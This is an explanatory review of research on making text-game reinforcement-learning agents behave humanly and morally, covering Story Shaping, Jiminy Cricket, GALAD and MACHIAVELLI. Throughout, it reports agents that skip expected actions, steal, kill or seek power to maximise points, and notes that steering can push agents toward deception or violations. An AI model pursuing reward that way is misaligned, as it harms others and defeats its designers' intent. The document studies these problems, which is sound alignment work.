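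Harrison and colleagues also showed recordings to 83 people and asked which of two agents acted more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent that earned reward only for bringing home drugs, people chose the story-trained agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times. But in 91 comparisons with a scripted agent that copied what most human players had done, people chose the script 42 times and the story-trained agent 14 times. The researchers think people preferred the script because the story-trained agent went to the bank partway through its search for a prescription. That was efficient, but the human players kept trying to get the prescription before they did anything else.

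When no examination failed, the story-trained agent and the script did exactly the same things. Even so, 12 of 33 responses rated one of them as more humanlike, so ratings like these are clearly noisy.

### Why existing stories aren't enough

Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, explains why researchers can't simply collect stories that people have already written. Storytellers leave out what they expect the audience to know, so the most widely expected actions are among the hardest to find in stories. A program could read thousands of news reports about bank robberies without learning what nearly all robberies have in common, because each report covers what made that robbery unusual. Likewise, a story about someone's day at work is unlikely to mention a shower unless something unusual happened, such as the water being cold.

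One solution is to ask people for stories about typical events. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used stories collected through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train an agent in a simulated bank robbery. Riedl also points to children's books, many of which explain what to expect at the doctor's office or on the first day of school.

Even a suitable story can skip steps the agent must take or mention actions it can't perform. Story Shaping, a method Riedl later developed with Peng and colleagues, works despite both problems and needs only one story, whereas the earlier approach needed dozens.

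### From a Pop-Tart to a reward

The designer first writes an exemplar story, a short text about how people ordinarily do the task. In the story for *9:05*, the narrator wakes up, eats a Pop-Tart for breakfast, takes a shower and begins work.

Before training, a language-processing model converts the story into triples. It finds each verb, who performs the action and what they act on, then replaces the verb with a standard label from VerbAtlas, which groups verbs by meaning. In Peng and colleagues' example, "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen).

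"I start my day with a Pop-Tart" is harder to convert. The verb is "start", so a literal conversion would produce something like (you, start, day), which doesn't match any useful command in the game. A human reader infers that the narrator eats the Pop-Tart. Peng and colleagues intend the story's graph to include details that follow from its events, and the trained agent nearly always ate the Pop-Tart, so some triple about it presumably matched. For the rest of this example, we'll assume the story produces (you, eat, Pop-Tart) and (you, use, shower).

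As the agent plays, it builds a second graph from the game in the way Q\*BERT normally does. The graph also records actions, so eating the Pop-Tart adds (you, eat, Pop-Tart). After each command, the method counts the triples that have just entered the game's graph and also appear in the story's graph. If there are $n$ of them, the agent earns a bonus of

$$r_s = n\rho$$

where ρ is the value of one match. Peng and colleagues add a second bonus, $r_e$, for discovering facts about the game. The agent's total reward for a step is

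$$r' = r + \alpha r_s + \beta r_e$$

Here $r$ is the game's own reward, and α and β control how much each bonus counts. Peng and colleagues don't report their values for α, β or ρ.

Suppose an agent that has explored the house in earlier games now eats the Pop-Tart. The game gives no reward for this and the agent discovers nothing new, so $r$ and $r_e$ are both zero. One triple matches the story, so the agent's reward is αρ. If it tries to eat the Pop-Tart again, no new triple enters the graph and it gets no further reward.

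The exploration bonus helps mainly early in training. In Ammanabrolu and colleagues' original design, the agent earns the bonus for each fact only once in all of training, so the bonus runs out when the agent has seen everything. The story bonus must be available again in each new game, or the agent would eventually have no incentive to eat breakfast.

### Why order and impossible events don't matter

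The story's graph doesn't record the order of events. Breakfast comes before the shower in the story, but in the game the bathroom is next to the bedroom, so showering first may be quicker. The agent can find the best order by trial and error, along with steps the story skips, such as walking to the kitchen.

Story events that are impossible in the game do no harm because the agent isn't penalized for leaving them out. One of the stories Peng and colleagues got from ChatGPT mentions a cup of coffee, but their version of *9:05* has no coffee. No policy can earn a bonus for drinking it, so the coffee doesn't affect which policy is best. If the agent had to follow the story in order, it could get stuck waiting for an event that can't happen.

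Failing to match a story event to a command can still cause trouble if the agent has a worse way of getting the same result. In Pharmacy World, the story included paying for medicine, but the method didn't connect paying with the right command, so an agent that could steal had no reason to pay.

Ignoring the order also discards information that people care about. In the story for another of Peng and colleagues' games, the narrator catches a cold and goes to the hospital because hot water and a shower didn't help. The triples can record the water, the shower and the doctor, but not that the narrator saw the doctor because the other two had failed. Apart from discounting, the agent would earn just as much for seeing the doctor first and drinking the water afterwards.

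### How large must the bonus be?

With a discount factor of 0.9, following the full routine in *9:05* costs the agent about 1.63 in return. The bonuses must be worth more than that after discounting. Peng and colleagues don't report when the matches occurred, so assume that one came at step 5 and the other at step 10 of a 16-step game. If each match is worth $b$ points, the routine beats leaving at once when

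$$b\,(0.9^{4} + 0.9^{9}) > 1.63$$

The bracketed term is about 1.04, so each match must be worth more than about 1.56 points. Peng and colleagues write $b$ as αρ.

A bonus just above 1.56 might still not produce the full routine, because the agent could do only half of it. Assume that the shower comes first and accounts for five of the nine extra steps, while the Pop-Tart accounts for four. The returns for the four possible routes are then:

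| Points per match | Leave at once | Pop-Tart only | Shower only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 2.40 | 2.23 | 2.07 |
| 1.6 | 2.66 | 2.79 | 2.62 | 2.70 |
| 2 | 2.66 | 3.06 | 2.88 | 3.12 |

With a bonus of 1 point per match, the agent should leave immediately. At 1.6 points, it should eat but not shower. It should do both only if the bonus is above about 1.84 points. A designer who chose 1.6 might see the agent skip the shower and conclude that the method had failed on that part of the story, when the bonus was too small.

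The exact thresholds depend on the assumed steps. They would be lower if the routine produced more matches, for example if the agent also earned a bonus for being in the kitchen.

Unlike a potential-based bonus, the story bonus is one the agent keeps at the end of the game, so it can change the best route. This also means the agent may not pursue the original goal. That wasn't a problem in *9:05*, because the agent could collect both bonuses and then increase its return further by going to work. In a game with a tight time limit, a large enough bonus could lead an agent to finish the routine even if that meant losing the game.

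### What the agents did

Peng and colleagues tested the method on *9:05* and on two games they built in TextWorld. In *Shopping*, the player wins by getting clothes from a mall. The exemplar story adds two optional actions, getting a coupon and trying on the clothes. In *See Doctor*, the player has to get medicine, and the story includes drinking hot water, taking a shower, seeing a doctor and getting a prescription.

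The two new games used the same scoring as *9:05*, with 2 commonsense points for each optional action at test time. In *Shopping*, however, the player had to use the coupon as well as get it. Each agent again played 20 test games.

| Game | Agent | Games won | Average steps | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | Ordinary | 20 | 7.25 | 0.40 of 4 |
| *9:05* | Story-trained | 20 | 16.30 | 3.90 of 4 |
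| *Shopping* | Ordinary | 20 | 6.30 | 0.90 of 4 |
| *Shopping* | Story-trained | 20 | 12.35 | 3.70 of 4 |
| *See Doctor* | Ordinary | 19 | 14.30 | 0.70 of 8 |
| *See Doctor* | Story-trained | 19 | 19.15 | 6.70 of 8 |

The story-trained agents won as often as the ordinary agents and did most of what their stories described. In *9:05*, the story-trained agent performed 39 of 40 optional actions over 20 games. In *See Doctor*, it performed 67 of 80, while the ordinary agent performed 7. The ordinary agent therefore got the medicine without seeing a doctor in at least 12 of its 19 wins.

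The ordinary agent did some of the things a person would do. In a sample transcript from *Shopping*, it hands money to the staff before taking the clothes. Peng and colleagues don't mention any way to steal them, so paying was probably necessary to win, as showering was in Cadre's original *9:05*.

As with *9:05*, Peng and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind for *Shopping* and *See Doctor*.

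### What people thought of them

The researchers recruited 30 people to compare transcripts. The published percentages fit panels of 11, 12 and 13 for the three games, which gives the following votes:

| Game | More common sense: story-trained / ordinary / tie | Easier to understand: story-trained / ordinary / tie |
|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 7 / 1 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 2 |
| *Shopping* | 8 / 1 / 3 | 5 / 4 / 3 |
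| *See Doctor* | 7 / 3 / 3 | 6 / 5 / 2 |

Peng and colleagues report statistically significant preferences on common sense for *9:05* and *Shopping*. With panels this small, whether a preference is significant can depend on the test. An exact two-sided sign test gives a p-value of about 0.07 for *9:05* (seven votes to one) and 0.04 for *Shopping* (eight to one), so *9:05* is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

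The three games together are more convincing. People chose the story-trained agent 22 times and the ordinary agent 5 times, a split that would be very unlikely if they had no real preference. (The votes aren't fully independent, since 30 people can't cast 36 votes without someone voting more than once.)

The votes on understandability were split 15 to 14, with seven ties. Peng and colleagues hoped only that the longer transcripts would be no harder to follow, and there is no sign in these votes that they were. Extra actions can make an agent's purpose less obvious, even when each is sensible. A reader who knows the goal is to buy clothes can immediately see why the agent pays for them, but may wonder why it first looked for a coupon.

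### Common sense or obedience to the story?

The commonsense score is a poor test of general common sense because it counts actions named in the story. The story for *9:05* mentions a Pop-Tart and a shower, and the agent scores points for both. *Shopping* and *See Doctor* are scored the same way. In their main text, Peng and colleagues define the score as the total bonus the agent earns during a test game, which is close to what training maximised. Their appendix instead defines it as fixed points for particular actions, which fits the maximum scores of 4 and 8. Under either definition, a high score shows that the agent followed the story.

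The human ratings partly answer this objection, because the raters did more than check the agent's actions against the story. Many thought the longer routines showed more common sense. But the researchers had written the stories to include sensible actions, so the ratings may reflect the researchers' common sense more than anything the agent learned.

A better test would score actions that people expect but the story leaves out. The exemplar story for *9:05* doesn't mention changing clothes, and Peng and colleagues don't report whether the agent changed clothes. The reward doesn't encourage it, and if changing takes an extra step, it lowers the return, as eating breakfast did before the story-based reward was added.

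Peng and colleagues describe stories as efficient because the listener fills in what the storyteller leaves out. The agent fills in only the steps that help it reach a reward. For example, it will walk to the kitchen because the Pop-Tart is there. A person who heard the same story would also assume that the narrator got dressed after the shower, but the agent wouldn't get dressed unless the game required it or something in the story's graph rewarded it. Story Shaping can therefore close the objective gap only for the actions in the story.

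### Was it the story or the exploration bonus?

The story-trained agent earned two bonuses. If the ordinary agent earned neither, then exploration might account for some of the difference between them.

The ordinary agent almost certainly had no exploration bonus, although Peng and colleagues never say so directly. They describe it as the same agent without Story Shaping, and they introduce both bonuses as part of Story Shaping. They also identify the ordinary agent as the standard Q\*BERT, which Ammanabrolu and colleagues trained on the game's reward alone.

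Exploration might have helped the story-trained agent find the Pop-Tart, but it probably doesn't explain why the agent was still eating it at the end of training, when such a small game would have had little left to discover. Peng and colleagues don't report results for an agent with the exploration bonus but no story, which would have settled the question.

Their experiment in LIGHT, the crowdsourced fantasy world, comes close to providing this control. They compared agents that all used Story Shaping but learned from different stories, so any consistent difference between the agents had to come from the stories.

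### A thief, an adventurer, a bum and a thug

The LIGHT game takes place in a small town with an armoury, a dungeon and several other places to visit, and it ends when the player reaches a meadow. Peng and colleagues wrote stories for four characters:

- The adventurer collects a sword, a shield, armour and a bow, then takes treasure from the dungeon.
- The thief takes gold bars from a manor and a small sack of gold from a sermon hall.
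- The bum wants to do as little as possible and stops only to take the donations in the town square.
- The thug finds a watchmaker who cheated him and hits him, and the watchmaker falls down dead.

They trained KG-A2C with each story. All four agents reached the meadow in every test game, which isn't hard on a map with an open route to the exit.

The researchers then told 29 people which character to look for and showed them two transcripts, one from the agent with that character's story and one from an agent with a different story.

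| Character | Chose the right agent | Chose the wrong agent | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Adventurer | 63% | 16% | 22% |
| Thug | 73% | 12% | 15% |
| Bum | 65% | 24% | 12% |

People chose correctly much more often than incorrectly for all four characters. Judging by the percentages, the thief, adventurer and thug each received between 31 and 33 ratings. That is more than the number of people, so some people must have rated the same character more than once. This makes the evidence somewhat weaker than the number of ratings suggests, but it still shows that changing the story changed the agent's behaviour in ways people could recognise.

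People recognised the thug most often. The agent playing him had learned to attack a man, which counted as a success because the attack was in the story. Peng and colleagues also gave each character its own version of the commonsense score, and the thug's version awards 5 points for hitting the watchmaker.

This is a reasonable way to build characters for a game, where the player may want to meet a convincing villain, but it shows that acting like a human and behaving well are different aims. Riedl had argued that agents which follow a society's values would naturally avoid harming people, and Georgia Tech's release describes Quixote as rewarding an agent for acting like a story's protagonist instead of its antagonist. But the thug is the protagonist of his story, and the method rewards whatever the story contains, so someone still has to choose a story worth imitating.

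### Letting ChatGPT write the story

For *9:05*, Peng and colleagues also trained agents with stories written by ChatGPT. They converted its three morning routines into triples and picked the story at random. These stories helped determine the reward, but ChatGPT did not directly choose the agent's commands during the game.

This partly addresses the worry that the agents looked sensible only because the researchers had picked the actions. When ChatGPT wrote the routines for *9:05*, it had seen nothing of the house beyond the first room. Peng and colleagues asked 34 people to compare these agents with ordinary ones. They report these results on common sense:

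| Game | Preferred the agent with ChatGPT's story | Preferred the ordinary agent | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| *9:05* | 71% | 14% | 14% |
| *Shopping* | 63% | 25% | 13% |
| LIGHT, thief | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| LIGHT, adventurer | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| LIGHT, thug | 65% | 12% | 24% |

The story-trained agents completed every test game. Raters also tended to find them easier to understand, although by a smaller margin in most cases. In *9:05*, for example, 57 per cent favoured the story-trained agent and 43 per cent the ordinary one. Peng and colleagues don't report commonsense scores for these agents.

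The results include a row for the thug, but according to the paper's appendix, the researchers left him out because ChatGPT's restrictions on violence kept it from writing his story. ChatGPT did write a story for the bum, who doesn't appear in the results. The simplest explanation is that the row is for the bum and is mislabeled.

The LIGHT results are also weaker evidence that ChatGPT can write a useful story without knowing the game. The prompt described nearly the whole map, including where the weapons and treasure were, and asked for a plan suited to each character. ChatGPT's story sent the adventurer to the armoury and the dungeon, as the researchers' own story did.

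ChatGPT's plan for the bum shows why ignoring the details can be useful. ChatGPT suggested taking gold from a ruined house, but its directions included a turn west, which on this map leads to the dungeon. An agent that followed them would have ended up in the wrong place. The triple that ChatGPT extracted from the plan records only that gold and shiny things are in the ruined house. It leaves out the faulty directions, so the agent could find its own way there.

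The same kind of triple can also reward the wrong thing. When Peng and colleagues asked ChatGPT to turn the adventurer's plan into triples, it produced facts such as (sword, in, armoury). That was already true at the start of the game, so an agent could match it by walking into the armoury and seeing the sword. It would earn nothing extra for picking the sword up.

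## Can social norms or records of human play override the score?

Many text games give points for actions that hurt someone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) found in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* that 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs of 25 commercial text games were immoral. In one scene the player earns points by gruesomely killing a lizard, and in another the player can blow pepper in a butler's face without penalty.

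An agent that learns to collect such points has an objective gap, like the robot that robs a pharmacy to save time. A designer would need a new story for each game, so several groups have looked instead for a source of judgement that can assess any command in any game.

### Changing one decision

Suppose an agent playing *Zork* is in the gallery, where taking the painting earns 4 points. It assigns a Q-value of 6 to "take painting" and 4 to leaving the room. If it chooses between them with probabilities proportional to $e^{Q}$, it takes the painting about 88 per cent of the time.

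Policy shaping changes this choice without changing the points. A classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, gives each command a score $f(a)$ for how immoral it is. If the score is above a threshold τ, the method lowers the command's value before the agent chooses:

$$Q'(o,a) = Q(o,a) - c\,\mathbb{1}[f(a) > \tau]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set the penalty $c$ to 10. With that penalty, the value of taking the painting falls from 6 to −4, and the agent takes it about three times in 10,000.

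Reward shaping instead subtracts from the points the agent receives. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried this, deducting 0.5 points for each immoral action. Taking the painting then gives 3.5 points, the value of that action falls to about 5.5, and the agent still chooses it 82 per cent of the time.

A deduction of 10 would also deter the agent, but only after it had taken the painting often enough to learn to expect the deduction. Policy shaping works from the first visit to the gallery. The advantage of reward shaping is that the deduction comes after the action, so it can depend on what happened. For example, the same command to open a cage might free an animal or let it attack someone.

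### Lessons from a children's comic

The classifier in *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) was trained on *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip. Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does, so each example can be labelled by which character it shows. The classifier was up to 90 per cent accurate on the comic, and 83 and 85 per cent accurate on two other collections of text. The researchers call it a *normative prior* because it biases the agent towards accepted behaviour before the agent has learned anything about the task.

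They built three small games in TextWorld:

- In Playground World, the player puts on sports gear, attends a team meeting and goes out to play. Helping or interrupting teammates is optional.
- In Superhero World, the player stops a bank robbery. The quick way is to beat an informant and shoot the robbers. Doing the informant a favour and persuading the robbers to surrender takes longer.
- In Clerk World, the player earns points for stamping forms in a post office. Each time the player helps a customer or a colleague, one form stops being worth anything.

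The classifier produces two raw scores for an action, $g$ for acceptable and $b$ for unacceptable. One agent, GG-pos, multiplied the game's reward by $g$. Another, GG-mix, multiplied it by $g - b$, which can turn a reward into a punishment. A third, GG-shaped, left the reward unchanged and used policy shaping, multiplying its own raw score for each command by $g - b$ before choosing one.

An ordinary agent learned to take the violent route in Superhero World and to help no one in Clerk World. In Superhero World, GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the peaceful route and still earned the maximum reward. GG-shaped also preferred the peaceful route, but less consistently.

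The ranking was the opposite in Clerk World, where GG-pos and GG-mix helped almost nobody. GG-shaped helped much more often, and its score was about 40 per cent of the highest any agent reached.

The formulas suggest why. Helping a customer earns no points, and multiplying zero by any level of approval still gives zero, so GG-pos and GG-mix got no more reward for helping than the ordinary agent did. This can't be the whole explanation, because about 40 per cent of GG-pos's actions in Playground World were optional good ones, which earned nothing either. But those actions didn't lose the agent any points, while helping in Clerk World did.

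GG-shaped's formula can make a command less likely when approval is strong. It multiplies the agent's raw score for the command by a large positive number, which lowers the score further when it is already negative. Adding or subtracting a penalty, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

### When the classifier is wrong

Any such method inherits the classifier's mistakes. On average, the *Goofus & Gallant* classifier scored shooting the robbers 0.32 for acceptable and 0.29 for unacceptable, while going south scored 0.28 and 0.37. It also rated annoying one's teammates as acceptable. The comic covers topics like sharing and chores, but probably includes little about robberies or directions.

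The wording of the actions also affected the agent's behavior. Crowd workers wrote three longer descriptions of each command, and the classifier used these instead of the commands themselves. When Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix on one set of descriptions at a time, it strongly preferred the peaceful route in Superhero World with two of the sets. With the other set, the classifier misclassified some actions, and the agent mixed peaceful and violent ones.

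### Jiminy Cricket

Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test this kind of agent in games that people had written to be played. They used 25 games by Infocom, the company behind *Zork*, whose source code had recently come to light. A team of students learned the programming language and spent six months labelling more than 400,000 lines of code. They named the result Jiminy Cricket, after Pinocchio's conscience. (TextQuests, a later benchmark for language models, reuses the labels.)

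Each label records whether an action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Murder is a 3, theft a 2 and attempted theft a 1. The agent never sees the labels during ordinary training. At the end, the researchers add up the seriousness ratings for everything bad it did to others in an episode.

The agent was CALM with a DRRN, retrained so that its language model had seen none of the 25 games. The conscience was RoBERTa, a language model with extra training on everyday moral judgements. Each agent started from five points in each game, ranging from the beginning to 80 per cent of the way through the walkthrough, because agents that always start at the beginning tend to get stuck before they meet many moral choices.

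"True labels" in the table means that the researchers replaced RoBERTa with the game's own labels, to show what a perfect classifier could achieve.

| Agent | Harm to others per episode | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| CALM, no conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward shaping with RoBERTa | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping with RoBERTa | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward shaping with true labels | 1.26 | 3.64% |
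| Policy shaping with true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Expert walkthrough | 14.12 | 100% |

Policy shaping with RoBERTa reduced harm by 39 per cent with almost no loss of points. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64 per cent, which is roughly the result of dividing the difference by the lower harm figure instead of the higher one. Half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*. Harm increased in three others, including *Zork II*.

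Policy shaping subtracted 10 from a command's value, while reward shaping subtracted only 0.5 from its reward, so part of policy shaping's advantage may come from the larger penalty.

It is also too early to conclude that giving an agent a conscience doesn't lower its score. All these agents earned less than 4 per cent of the points, so they rarely got far enough to have to choose between behaving well and finishing the game. The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary immoral actions but still involve far more harm than any agent caused, which suggests that a full score requires some harm. An agent that could finish these games would probably lose more points by refusing to do harm.

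RoBERTa was itself unreliable, with 63.4 per cent accuracy on a hard set of moral questions. The researchers gave it only the command, with "I" in front and a full stop after, so at the gallery its input would have been "I take painting." It would give the same score to someone taking a painting off their own wall.

### Judging a command in context

*Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with an agent called GALAD, which gives its judge, Delphi, the recent text of the game as well as the command. Delphi is a language model with 11 billion parameters, trained on 1.7 million human judgements about everyday situations.

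Consulting a model that large at every step would be too slow, so GALAD consults it only in advance. Its own small language model learns to suggest commands from transcripts of play, as CALM does, but weights each example by Delphi's opinion of it:

$$L = \lambda\,\big(1 - P(\text{bad})\big)\,L_{\text{seq}}$$

Here $L_{\text{seq}}$ is the ordinary training error for predicting the command, and λ is a constant. If Delphi gives a command a 0.9 probability of being bad, that example counts a tenth as much as one with a probability of 0. The model is therefore trained less on harmful commands and suggests them less often. A DRRN then picks among the suggestions.

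This limits which commands the agent can choose from instead of penalising some of them. If "take painting" isn't among the suggestions, the DRRN can't choose it, however many points it would earn. The limit is soft, though, because the suggestions can still include a harmful command.

The table also covers 25 games, 24 of which are in Hendrycks and colleagues' results. Its harm scores don't account for how serious the harm is, so they are lower than those in the earlier table.

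| Agent | Harm | Share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| CALM | 2.35 | 3.48% |
| Policy shaping with RoBERTa | 1.48 | 3.39% |
| The same, with GALAD's extra transcripts | 2.16 | 3.62% |
| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76% |
| GALAD plus policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54% |
| GALAD plus reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45% |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that GALAD reduced harm by 25 per cent. That figure is for harm divided by progress, and harm itself fell by 15 per cent, from 1.48 to 1.26. The fairer comparison may be with the agent that had the same extra transcripts, because the transcripts greatly changed its behaviour. GALAD did 42 per cent less harm than that agent and earned slightly more points.

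Adding reward shaping to GALAD made it worse in both respects. The researchers think this is because the agent must then learn two conflicting things from one reward. They also reversed GALAD's weighting so that it favoured commands Delphi rated as bad. Harm rose to 2.20 and the share of points fell to 3.49 per cent, so favouring these commands didn't help the agent score at this level of play.

The recent text still doesn't show the judge what an action will lead to. In *Ethics in Action*, Li, Devidze and colleagues (2024) object that methods that score each action separately ignore the moral value of the situations that follow. Stealing a key is bad, but it might be the only way to free a prisoner. Their method builds morality into the training objective as a constraint, so that the agent can weigh later consequences. In *Stay Moral and Explore*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) add a separate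 morality-learning component to the agent and report better scores and fewer immoral actions than earlier methods on the Jiminy Cricket games.

### Whose norms?

Even a judge that understood the context perfectly would need someone's standards to apply. Ammanabrolu and colleagues tested the Jiminy Cricket labels by showing crowd workers 210 labelled situations, each with the 15 turns before it and each judged by five people. The workers considered 81 per cent of the situations morally significant. They agreed with the label about whether the action was good or bad 67 per cent of the time, but agreed with the full label, which includes who was affected and how seriously, only 24 per cent of the time.

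Some of this disagreement is about context. The students labelled the code line by line, so breaking into a house counts as bad regardless of what happened before. In *Zork*, an agent earns its first points by getting into the white house. Someone who has read the opening may think the house is abandoned, because its door is boarded, and may not consider entering it burglary.

The workers also disagreed with each other. Any two of them agreed on whether an action was good or bad 83 per cent of the time, but much of that could be chance if most of the actions were obviously one or the other. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people reading the transcripts might see a difference as small as the one between 1.48 and 1.26 as larger, smaller or absent.

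Both groups that trained agents on human judgements warn that their sources lean towards Western norms. Al Nahian and colleagues add that norms change. *Goofus & Gallant* shows what its creators expected of a good child when they drew the strip, and some of that may seem odd now.

One response is to let the user supply the standards. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on the Jiminy Cricket games with a small amount of human feedback. They report that the method reduced immoral behaviour in a variety of games and can adapt to different personal values.

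That works for one user, but an agent may affect several people who disagree. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes an advisor, also named Jiminy, that represents each party's norms as a set of arguments. It first checks whether the arguments already settle the matter, then whether combining everyone's norms does. If neither works, it applies rules about whose view takes priority in that context. Someone still has to write those rules, even in the paper's smart home example, where they are fairly easy to imagine.

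### MACHIAVELLI

Jiminy Cricket can't show much about how far good behaviour lowers the score, because its agents hardly score. In 2023 Pan, Chan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 games in which the player picks from a short list of options instead of typing commands, and agents make more progress in them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) recommends games of this type for testing moral behaviour, on the grounds that simple grid worlds can test only narrow ethical questions.

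The collection has more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for points, achievements and three kinds of bad behaviour:

- *Ethical violations* are actions that break a rule, such as deceiving, stealing, spying or killing. There are 13 types, and each scene with a violation adds one to the total.
- *Power-seeking* is the agent's gain in physical energy, money, social influence and influence over other people's well-being.
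- *Disutility* is the number of scenes in which the agent makes other characters worse off.

In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used ten of the games, chosen because they contain many kinds of violation. They trained one DRRN on reward alone and another on reward with an artificial conscience, which lowered the value of options that a classifier flagged as harmful, much as in Jiminy Cricket. They also tested a language model, Llama 2, without training it on the games.

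In the table, points are a percentage of those available. The other columns are scaled so that an agent choosing at random scores 100.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power | Disutility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on reward | 29.7 | 162 | 164 | 177 |
| Trained on reward with a conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 | 98 |
| Llama 2, asked to behave ethically | 12.4 | 97 | 99 | 101 |

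Training on reward more than doubled the points and raised all three kinds of bad behaviour by well over half. The conscience removed most of that increase and lowered the agent's score by about 2 points, or 7 per cent. This is better evidence than Jiminy Cricket provides that an agent can behave much less badly with only a modest loss of points, because the agent here was good at collecting them.

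Llama 2 behaved better than the reward-trained agent, but its behavior and score were almost identical to the random agent's. An agent that hardly pursues the goal has few opportunities to hurt anyone. Pan and colleagues had used GPT-4, a much stronger model, so these figures are not a replication of the 2023 result and don't show how current language models behave.

### Steering an agent after training

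Training a new agent for each set of norms is slow. Mujtaba and colleagues instead took the finished reward-trained agent and changed its choices during play. They call this test-time policy shaping, and it uses a weighted average:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

$P_{\text{agent}}$ is the agent's probability for each option, and $P_{\text{classifier}}$ is the classifier's, which is higher for options that seem free of a chosen violation, such as killing. Setting the weight α to 0 gives the original agent, and setting it to 1 uses only the classifier's probabilities.

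At α = 0.5, the agent earned 15.6 points, close to half its original score, and averaged 100 violations. At α = 1, it earned 11.9 points, the same as choosing at random, with 95 violations. The agent trained with a conscience had slightly more violations, 106, but earned 27.7 points, so by overall totals it balanced score and violations better.

The averaging probably explains much of the loss. Suppose the agent must get past a guard, and gives killing him a probability of 0.90, bribing him 0.08 and turning back 0.02. The classifier gives these 0.02, 0.49 and 0.49. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the agent still kills the guard 46 per cent of the time. Averaging at this weight can never cut a harmful option's probability by more than half, whereas subtracting 10 from the option's value would nearly eliminate it.

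Now suppose the next scene is harmless and the agent again gives one option a probability of 0.90. The classifier flags none of the three options and gives each a probability of one third. The probability of the agent's preferred option falls to 0.62, so the agent plays worse even though its choice needed no correction.

False alarms would add to this. Only about 100 of the nearly 20,000 examples involve killing. The classifiers were about 89 per cent accurate on average. A classifier that was right 90 per cent of the time on both killings and harmless options would catch 90 of the killings and wrongly flag about 2,000 harmless options.

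The method does better when the goal is to reduce one particular type of violation. For each of the ten types, an agent steered against that type at α = 0.5 committed fewer violations of that type than the conscience-trained agent did, though the difference for killing was tiny. The totals above don't show this because they average over agents that were each steered against a single type. But reducing one kind of harm can increase another. Steering agents away from killing tended to go with more deception, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games.

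A user can also use policy shaping to make an agent behave less morally. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience-trained agent towards violations, deception and killing rose nearly to the level of the agent trained without a conscience. The method isn't specific to morality. *Persona Dynamics* (2025) applies it to the Jiminy Cricket games with a personality classifier in place of a moral one, to give agents traits such as openness.

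### Staying close to human play

These classifiers would do little to make an agent eat breakfast. In *9:05*, the agent's shortcut consists of going west and opening doors, which no reasonable judge would call immoral. The problem is the actions the agent skips, and records of human play could help because they include harmless actions that earn no reward.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, use such records by penalising the agent for departing from them. They first train a model to imitate human players. Call its probabilities $\pi_0$. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

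$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The left-hand sum is the expected return. The right-hand sum, called the KL divergence, measures how far π is from human play and is zero when the two are identical. The number λ sets the size of the penalty for differing from human play.

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't increase the total. This requires $Q(a) - \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$ to be the same for every action, and rearranging gives

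$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

So the agent starts from what people do and shifts towards actions with a higher return.

The morning in *9:05* can be treated as one choice between following the full routine and leaving at once. If 80 per cent of people follow the routine, the odds in its favour are 4 to 1. Following the routine lowers the return by 1.63, which multiplies those odds by $e^{-1.63/\lambda}$. At λ = 1, the odds fall to about 0.78 to 1, and the agent follows the routine 44 per cent of the time.

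| λ | How often the agent follows the routine |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 64% |
| 5 | 74% |
| No limit | 80% |

The agent never follows the routine more often than people do, however large λ is. It also never completely stops following it, whereas an agent trained on the reward alone would. The human records already contain the actions that matter, so nobody has to list them the way someone writing an exemplar story does.

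The penalty gives weaker protection against harm, because it rules out only actions that people never take. Suppose 1 per cent of players steal the medicine, and stealing adds 2 to the return. The agent then steals 7 per cent of the time at λ = 1 and 36 per cent at λ = 0.5.

### Where the penalty has worked

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea in chess, Go, the cooperative card game Hanabi, and a version of Diplomacy without conversation. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form and break alliances. For chess and Go, they used a standard search method that implicitly includes a similar penalty. A model trained to imitate chess players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2 per cent of such players' moves. Adding search that stayed close to the model raised this to 54.3 per cent and produced much stronger play.

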